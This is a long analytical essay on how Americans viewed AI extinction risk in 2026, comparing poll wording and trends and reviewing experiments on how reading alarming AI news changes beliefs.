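The share of Americans who get news from AI chatbots has grown since 2025, according to the Pew Research Center report *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). Of those who do, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. A chatbot can combine a wire story, a trade publication and a blog in one answer. This might give people a wider view than any single outlet would, but it also makes it harder for researchers to find out whose reporting people have read.

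Few people probably get all their news from one kind of outlet, but nobody seems to have measured this for AI news. Without that data, the best way to find out whether people have heard only part of the story about AI risk is to ask them what they believe.

### What Americans believed in September 2026

Several pollsters happened to be asking about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of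 AI* (Futurism, 2026).

On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

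The Politico and Quinnipiac figures are ten points apart, but they don't conflict. Politico asked about the size of the risk, while Quinnipiac asked about concern, which also depends on how bad the outcome would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably call the risk small and still be very concerned about it. "Moderate risk" could also mean 5% to one respondent and 50% to another, so the poll can't show how many Americans agree with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

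Some headlines described the respondents' estimate of risk as an emotion. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that a majority "see risk". The same people "fear" it in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and are "terrified" in Landymore's headline. Many of them may be terrified, but a large part of the 63% is the 26% who chose "moderate".

The answer options a poll offers also affect responses on policy. In Politico's poll, 48% favored pausing development and 31% favored continuing it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Some people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

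A middle option has a similar effect on questions about general mood. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research site Our World in Data. In Pew's survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so that finding is reliable, though the size of the gap depends on the wording.

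Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on which answers are counted. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to be "very concerned" about AI, but the gap fell to 11 points when the "somewhat concerned" were included, at 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. A reporter could cite that one question as evidence that the parties are divided over AI or that they largely agree.

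Most people don't answer surveys, which weakens all these polls. Pew recruits its panel from a random sample of addresses, one of the better methods. In October 2026, 88% of the panel members it approached took part in its survey on AI. But the response rate falls to 3% after counting people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out, according to Park (2026), in *Methodology*. Pollsters adjust for age, education and other known characteristics. It is harder to adjust for interest in public affairs, and people who agree to answer surveys for years may well follow the news more than other people do.

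### Did heavy coverage change opinion?

To measure change in opinion, pollsters have to repeat a question, preferably with the same wording and method. Quinnipiac has repeated questions on daily life and jobs, Gallup (2026) on jobs, and YouGov (2025) on AI's effect on society and on extinction. YouGov's extinction question asks how concerned people are, if at all, that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked it on 3 April 2023, the spring after ChatGPT's release, in a poll of 20,810 adults. YouGov (2023) repeated it with 1,989 adults on 20 November.

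| Pollster | Opinion | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
| YouGov | AI will have negative effects on society | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
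| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |

Quinnipiac's question about daily life comes closest to a before-and-after test of the September coverage. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, and the share expecting more good than harm stayed at 34%. Each poll has its own sampling error, so the margin for a change between two polls is larger than the margin for either one:

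margin for a change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change between the two polls is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. That rules out a large increase on this question between March and September. An 11-point increase had come between April 2025 and March 2026, months before Coxon's posts.

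The warnings may still have had an effect. The question is about day-to-day life, and someone newly afraid of extinction within ten years has no reason to change their mind about whether AI helps with homework or shopping. The effects of good and bad news could also have cancelled out over the six months. Quinnipiac's March release reported no question about survival, so there is no March figure to compare with the 73% in September. In March, 38% of Americans were "very concerned" about AI in general, and in September 38% were very concerned about survival, but the questions were different and the match is a coincidence.

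YouGov's figures by ideology seem to show a much larger change. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

News coverage is only one possible cause of this, because the comparison covers more than three years. In that time AI improved greatly, more people began using it, the dispute over data centres grew, and a Republican president took the industry's side against regulation. Conservatives may have heard the same warnings as liberals and discounted them because Trump did. The groups may also have changed, since some people who now call themselves liberal wouldn't have in 2023.

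The article counts don't fit a simple media explanation either. Allaham and colleagues found that, up to October 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in a slightly larger share of their articles on AI harms than left-leaning outlets did. If mentions alone drove concern, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals. But coverage may have changed since then, and outlets can mention the risk in order to mock it.

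YouGov's results for all adults are another reason for caution, because the trend depends on the starting date. Concern about extinction fell by 9 points between April 2023 and March 2025, then rose by 6 points by June 2025. The June poll's margin of error was about 4 points. If March's was the same, a change between the two polls has to exceed about 5.7 points to stand out from chance, and the 6-point rise barely does. The highest of the four figures for this question, 46%, comes from April 2023, less than two weeks after the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That timing would fit a burst of worry that later faded, but YouGov's table of results starts with that poll, so it doesn't show whether concern had risen that spring.

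In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. By August 2023 the share was 52%, the same as in the recent survey that Roser reports. This is about as clear a jump as opinion polls on AI show. It coincided with a surge in news coverage, but also with millions of people trying a chatbot for the first time, and the polls can't separate the effects of the two.

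#### Changes that come from the wording

Polls on the pace of AI could easily mislead someone looking for an effect of the September warnings. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in May 2026, and its July poll put the figure at 63%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% at the end of September, from a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that worry fell during the summer and that two weeks of frightening headlines did not revive it.

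The May answers add up to 100%, but July's add up to 89%, which suggests that the July poll let people say they weren't sure. Excluding the undecided raises July's figure from 63% to 71% (63 ÷ 89), the same as in May. A different organisation ran the September poll with a different panel, so its result can't be added to the series.

Changes in method can have the same effect. By July 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) was weighting its samples to match party identification and the 2024 election result. Unless a pollster makes the same adjustments every time, a shift of a few points may come from the weighting.

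#### What else was changing

Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, after the extinction coverage had peaked. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park and two colleagues, 2026) reports that views of AI had become more negative and more people thought it was moving too fast. But the concerns that rose sharply were about the environment and schools, with young adults behind much of the increase, so the September headlines can at best partly explain the change in opinion. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults' concern was already growing in August, especially about jobs. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026), on the technology site Engadget, instead emphasised people's wariness about what AI will do to news and human relationships.

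Different worries about AI can move in opposite directions. YouGov found that the share of American workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31% between August 2024 and June 2025, while over much of the same period more Americans came to expect AI to harm society. People are also more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected fewer jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete. News coverage might explain this gap, since people know their own workplace directly and learn about the national labour market mostly from others, but ordinary optimism about oneself would also produce it.

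None of these questions measures agenda setting, because respondents didn't have to rank AI against other issues. A voter can believe that AI might end humanity and still choose a candidate because of rent or immigration. When the magazine The Argument discussed its polling, one participant, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that it would take "a crisis" to make AI matter more to voters. The magazine's director of political data compared the issue to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

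### Worry is easier to measure than understanding

Most of these poll questions don't show how much people who fear AI know about it, though a few show whether respondents can distinguish one danger from another.

When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Only 12% gave no opinion, so most people could make the distinction when asked. It is close to the one Bengio and colleagues draw between malicious use and loss of control. The result is a useful corrective to the September coverage, much of which was about systems escaping control. Since 73% were concerned about survival and 33% put autonomous agents first, at least 40% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not put autonomous agents first.

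People can also hold several concerns at once. A 2026 YouGov poll about technology in general found 84% of Americans concerned about its effects on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. It also found 41% concerned that some technology would end the human race. At least 25% of Americans (84 + 41 − 100) were therefore worried about both misinformation and extinction. That is about six in ten of those worried about extinction, and the real share is almost certainly higher.

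At least in these answers, fear of extinction adds to more ordinary worries instead of replacing them. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many thought the same about protecting workers. This is limited evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, because poll respondents can call every issue important. The critics' complaint is mainly about politicians and newspapers, who have to choose among issues.

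AI looks less prominent as an extinction risk when polls also ask about other causes. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war and 34% climate change. In an older YouGov poll that asked about nine possible causes separately, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 62% for an act of God.

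#### What people say they know

Many polls ask people to rate their own knowledge. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 19% said hardly anything. Half of those who claimed a great deal of knowledge were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who claimed hardly any. But those who claimed the most knowledge were also more excited, so the difference in concern isn't simply due to people becoming afraid of AI as they learn about it.

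Polls are similarly mixed on how experience with AI relates to people's views of it. In YouGov's older poll on extinction, 63% of frequent AI users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. But in June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one. The same person could hold both views, finding the tools alarming because they are impressive.

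Self-reported confidence is weak evidence of ability. In March, 56% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were confident they could tell a real video from an AI-generated fake, while 28% said they had shared a video they later found out was AI-generated. The 28% excludes people who shared one without ever finding out. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, describes Americans' knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep". The institute campaigns on catastrophic risk, so it has an interest in how the public sees the subject, but this finding doesn't obviously help its cause.

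Properly testing what audiences learn from AI coverage would require some agreement on what the public ought to know. *Briefing #1* (2025), a research summary from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reports that researchers haven't agreed on what AI literacy includes and still need validated measures of it. It treats the effect of current reporting on AI literacy as an open question. It does report that audiences tend to overestimate how much newsrooms use AI and how independently the software works there.

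Pollsters could have run such a test on the September coverage by asking whether the person who put the risk of extinction above 10% still worked at Anthropic, and whether he was talking about the systems people already use. The answers would have shown whether mistakes in the coverage had reached the public. The Politico poll, which included a question about motives, came a little closer than most to measuring understanding. About half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. Evidently many people distrust AI executives but still take their warnings seriously, a position Moore also argued for in *Christianity Today*.

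### Beliefs and news sources

The most direct evidence would be a survey that asks people both what they read and what they believe about AI, but such surveys seem to be rare. Pollsters usually break down results by party, age and education, partly because every poll includes enough people in each of those groups.

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies and makes decision-making tools, examined 16 concerns about AI and found that demographic characteristics accounted for only 8% of the differences between people in overall concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual noticeably predicted concern, and both effects were modest. Political alignment made no significant difference, unlike in the polls of September 2026. The remaining differences could reflect news coverage, but also personality, experience at work or noise in the survey answers. The link with spirituality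 isn't evidence of influence from religious outlets, since spiritual people may not read them.

Party is a poor stand-in for news habits here because the four kinds of outlet don't line up with the parties. A Republican investor and a Democratic one may both read *The Wall Street Journal*. Democrats and Republicans do tend to prefer different outlets, which sometimes makes party a rough stand-in, but they also differ in whom they trust, where they live and what their leaders tell them.

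Even a large survey with good questions about news would be affected by self-selection. For example, 60% of a technology site's readers might worry about loss of control over AI, compared with 40% of other people. If 58% of those readers were already worried when they first visited the site, reading it could account for only two of the twenty points. Researchers could better estimate the effect of reading the news by surveying the same people several times and recording what they read in between, though worried readers would still tend to click on worrying stories.

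People also pick up ideas about AI from sources that questions about news would miss, such as films. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and described a train of self-driving trucks running day and night along Interstate 35. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody".

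## What experiments show about the effect of reading about AI risk

People who already worry about AI choose worrying stories about it, so experimenters isolate a story's effect by deciding who reads it. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether they read a story about loss of control over AI or read nothing. People who were already worried, or who have just watched *The Terminator*, are equally likely to end up in either group. The coin toss also balances characteristics that nobody measured, which a pollster can't adjust for. If the readers are clearly more worried than the non-readers afterwards, the story is the most likely reason.

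The groups are never perfectly balanced. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of four percentage points in the share who are worried when each group has 1,000 people, and a gap of about 14 points when each has 100. A small experiment can therefore miss a substantial effect.

A survey experiment on news usually takes less than an hour. A company supplies participants from its panel of paid volunteers, and software assigns some to read headlines or articles and others to a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the groups' average answers.

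### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In September 2026 Bode accused the press of distracting the public from present harms with talk of doom. The complaint dates back to at least 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* told people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article published in 2024, quotes that line in order to answer it. The complaint could be that readers might worry less about biased algorithms after reading about extinction, or that institutions such as newspapers and legislatures might neglect one subject while they are busy with the other.

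*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from the harms AI is already causing. The experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced each sample by ideology and gender.

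One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about harms AI is already causing, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would see different subjects but the same kind of writing.

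Participants then answered up to three questions about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits: whether AI was likely to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
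|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but very close |
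| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction in the last column accounts for testing many predictions at once. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and even if all were false, three or four would seem to come true by chance at the usual significance threshold.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose a little. In June, participants in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

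The exception is the May result, in which readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less, as the distraction claim predicts. The June experiment used the same question with a larger sample and found no such drop. Its published figures imply that the true effect was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale, which rules out a large distraction effect among those participants but not a very small one. It also provides no evidence about British readers, who made up half the May sample.

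People can also rate every danger as serious, so ratings are a lenient test of whether one worry displaces another. Rankings are stricter because they force people to choose. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the earlier experiments but based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Their article's title is a stronger claim than Hoes's summary in the University of Zurich's announcement, which is only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

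### Newspaper space, money and lawmakers' time

The experiments refute the idea that readers simply trade worry about one risk for worry about another. They can't settle whether institutions make such a trade-off. A reader can worry about both risks, but an editor who leads with extinction has to put another story elsewhere, and a donor can spend a grant only once.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that warnings about AI risk distract individuals from present harms. It leaves open whether such warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

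*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, assesses the distraction argument premise by premise. One premise is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to regulate future AI systems instead of current ones. The paper finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms hasn't fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction.

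The growth in political attention to present harms suggests that they haven't vanished from politics, but stories about extinction could still have slowed that growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature held 10 hearings on biased algorithms one year and 15 the next, when extinction was in the news. The extinction stories reduced the number of hearings if the legislature would have held 20 without them, and increased it if the legislature would have held only 12. To find out which happened, someone would have to compare similar legislatures, or similar newsrooms, that differed in how much they heard about extinction.

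### Other tests of alarming texts

Newer studies also find that a frightening text can change some opinions, though most of these studies are weaker than Hoes and Gilardi's. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited American Prolific users between January and May 2026 and gave them packets of real articles to read. Excluding anyone who did badly on a reading test left 815 people. One packet, called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms.

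After reading the Doomsday packet, the 97 participants assigned to it had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, even though that topic is much closer to what "Doomsday" suggests.

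The analysis of this packet compares readers' answers with their own earlier answers rather than with those of a control group. The safety-testing questions also differed before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change in those answers. The result for opinion about society comes from a single item and is more convincing.

The experiment was mainly designed to test the effect of describing AI in humanlike language. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, some with phrases about how models "think and make the decisions they do" and some without. The wording made little or no difference to almost all of their opinions. The Associated Press's advice against such language may still be right for the sake of accuracy. But reading such language once doesn't seem to change how people see AI, though Hou and colleagues point out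 that reading it for years might.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI, developed largely unimpeded, would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

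Most people didn't change their estimates, but 29 of the 35 who did raised them. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, whereas two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. If this pattern is real, a burst of coverage like September's would mostly affect people new to the argument. But the sample is small, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. The audience's starting estimates were also unusual compared with those of AI researchers, who gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question in 2023.

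An even weaker example is a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned. Wilson asked participants to report how their own concern had changed, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

Advocates have also tested which warnings people find most compelling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans groups of four messages, drawn at random from a set of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper aims to find messages that will get the public to demand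 regulation. It treats extinction as a serious danger, so the low score for existential risk did not favor its cause.

This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, because a message can change what people believe and still be a poor reason to sign a petition. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that even the top-ranked ones would get anyone to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real.

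Trippenbach and colleagues argued that bold warnings of death attract attention and then make people defensive. The warnings of September 2026 did attract attention, but view counts can't show whether they moved people to do anything.

### Frames and messengers

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) offers the cleanest test of how good and bad news about AI affect readers. It concerns AI's environmental harm, which general news had mostly ignored up to 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, or to read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The good news raised the rating by about 21 points, and the bad news lowered it by about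 29.

These are large effects. The bad news moved opinion by about 15% of the scale, compared with 6% or 7% for Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines on their five-point scale. One possible reason is that people had heard less about AI's energy use and so had weaker opinions to begin with. The bad news also lowered people's expectations of AI's overall effect on humanity by about 10 points, so a story about one harm can affect how readers see AI as a whole.

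People who read either text felt less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by roughly four or five points out of 100. Perhaps reading about the subject made them notice how little they knew. If so, someone who reads more widely could end up better informed but less confident, which is another reason to distrust polls that ask people to rate their own knowledge.

Half the readers of each text learned that it came from a scientist and the other half that it came from a news outlet. The source hardly mattered, since the bad news lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the news outlet. But the outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so the two sources were closely related, and neither had anything to sell. The result is weak evidence of whether people would believe an AI executive, an employee who had just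 resigned or a pastor. No published experiment seems to have compared warnings about AI from those sources.

Other experiments on framing are less directly about news coverage of AI risk. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants read favourable or unfavourable articles about robots that work beside people in factories. They judged the favourable articles more positively, which confirms that they noticed the slant but does not show whether it changed their opinion of robots. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 2,000 people saw a page of search results on a public issue. For most of them, the page included an AI-written summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and these summaries shifted their attitudes and support for policies. A frame can therefore reach people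 through an AI summary even if they never open an article.

Disagreement among experts is a bigger gap in the research. Reporters have to decide whether to quote a sceptic beside a warning, but nobody seems to have tested how quoting one affects readers' beliefs about AI risk. At Harvard, the moderator put counterarguments to Soares and the average estimate still rose, but no second audience heard only the talk, so the effect of the counterarguments is unknown. The Associated Press accidentally produced suitable material for a test in September, when its first report on Coxon's resignation included neither the colleagues who agreed with him nor the sceptics, and its later version included both. An experimenter could show each version to a different group of participants, and show two more groups the first report with only the colleagues or only the sceptics added.

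### One reading, measured at once

Nearly all these studies measure people's opinions minutes after a single reading. The participants were paid and had no distractions, and those in Hou and colleagues' study had to pass a test. Someone scrolling past the same headline on a phone may not take it in, and may see a joke about it a moment later.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that reading for an experimenter can have a very different effect from reading by choice. The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks for eight weeks. Some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal version and then, in the final survey,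 had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, and eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved it by 0.034. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects equal 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. The quiet persuasion had less effect mainly because basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned it.

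A survey experiment on news measures how a story affects the people who read it, but its effect on the public also depends on how many people read it. If an extinction story raises a rating by 0.28 points among its readers and one adult in ten reads it, the average for all adults rises by 0.028, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. This may partly explain why experiments seem to show larger effects of news than polls do. The share of people who came across the warnings in September 2026 was probably far higher than in a normal month, so polls and experiments should have produced more similar results then.

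Effects also fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. About 60% of the resulting change remained three weeks later, which is fairly durable for one conversation, but nobody seems to have followed readers of AI news for that long.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is also limited as evidence about divided coverage. Each group read about only one kind of risk, or only about benefits, so no group read a mix. Every headline imitated the same newspaper, so the experiment can't show whether a warning affects readers differently in *Christianity Today* than in *The Wall Street Journal*.

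### Experiments that change what people read for weeks

Researchers have changed people's news habits for weeks or months, though not to study AI risk. In *Making Teenagers Read Newspapers*, Briole, Cage and Prat (2026) randomly assigned 243 French high schools, with 9,628 students, to receive free newspaper subscriptions, media education, both or neither. Students who got subscriptions read much more news. In deprived schools, students' knowledge of the news rose by 0.20 to 0.31 standard deviations.

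In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. Some were to follow news organisations, and the others accounts about cooking, cinema or art. The news group learned more about current affairs and got better at telling true stories from false ones, though they didn't feel better informed.

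People will switch to an outlet they would normally avoid if they are paid to. According to CJR (2022), the political scientists David Broockman and Josh Kalla recruited about 800 regular Fox News viewers in 2020 and paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. Those viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week and took regular quizzes on what they had seen.

In July, Briole (2026) registered a longer trial, *Access to Information, News Consumption and Democratic Participation*, which was due to finish on 1 December 2026. It gave some young adults nine months of free access to a national daily newspaper, sent others recommendations of free news, and gave a control group neither. It provides one newspaper rather than different mixes of outlets. No published experiment seems to have varied the mix of general, business, technology and religious outlets that people read and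 then measured what they knew or feared about AI.

Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers could recruit several thousand adults, ask what they know about AI risk and what worries them about it, and randomly assign them to six groups for six months. Four groups would each get subscriptions to a different kind of outlet, the fifth would get all four kinds, and the sixth would get magazines about cooking or film. Everyone could get the same number of articles in a daily email, because otherwise the mixed group might learn more just by reading more.

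At the end, and again a few months later, participants would answer questions about facts that only some of the outlets had reported. To test agenda setting, they would name the country's main problems in their own words. They would also list every danger from AI they could think of. To check for distraction, they would then rank those dangers or divide an imaginary budget among them. If divided coverage leaves people with a partial picture, the single-outlet groups should know less than the mixed group about whatever their outlet left out.

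The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a common rule is:

people per group ≈ 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2, the lower end of the gain in knowledge in deprived French schools, requires 16 / 0.04 = 400 people per group, or 2,400 across all six groups. Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 per group, or 9,600 in all. A sample of 9,600 is safer because the difference between one kind of news and several is probably subtler than the difference between news and no news. Detecting an effect as small as that of eight weeks of quiet persuasion would take nearly 14,000 people per group.

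Many participants wouldn't read what they were sent. The researchers would still have to compare everyone assigned to each group, because comparing only those who read the material would reintroduce self-selection, as they would be the more interested participants. Participants would also keep hearing about AI from friends, television and chatbots. This is useful here because the question is whether people learn from other sources what an outlet leaves out.

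Free subscriptions would also send church magazines to people who would never choose one, and we may learn little from their reactions about the magazines' real readers. Researchers could reduce this problem by first asking people which outlets they prefer, then reporting results separately for those who got their choice.
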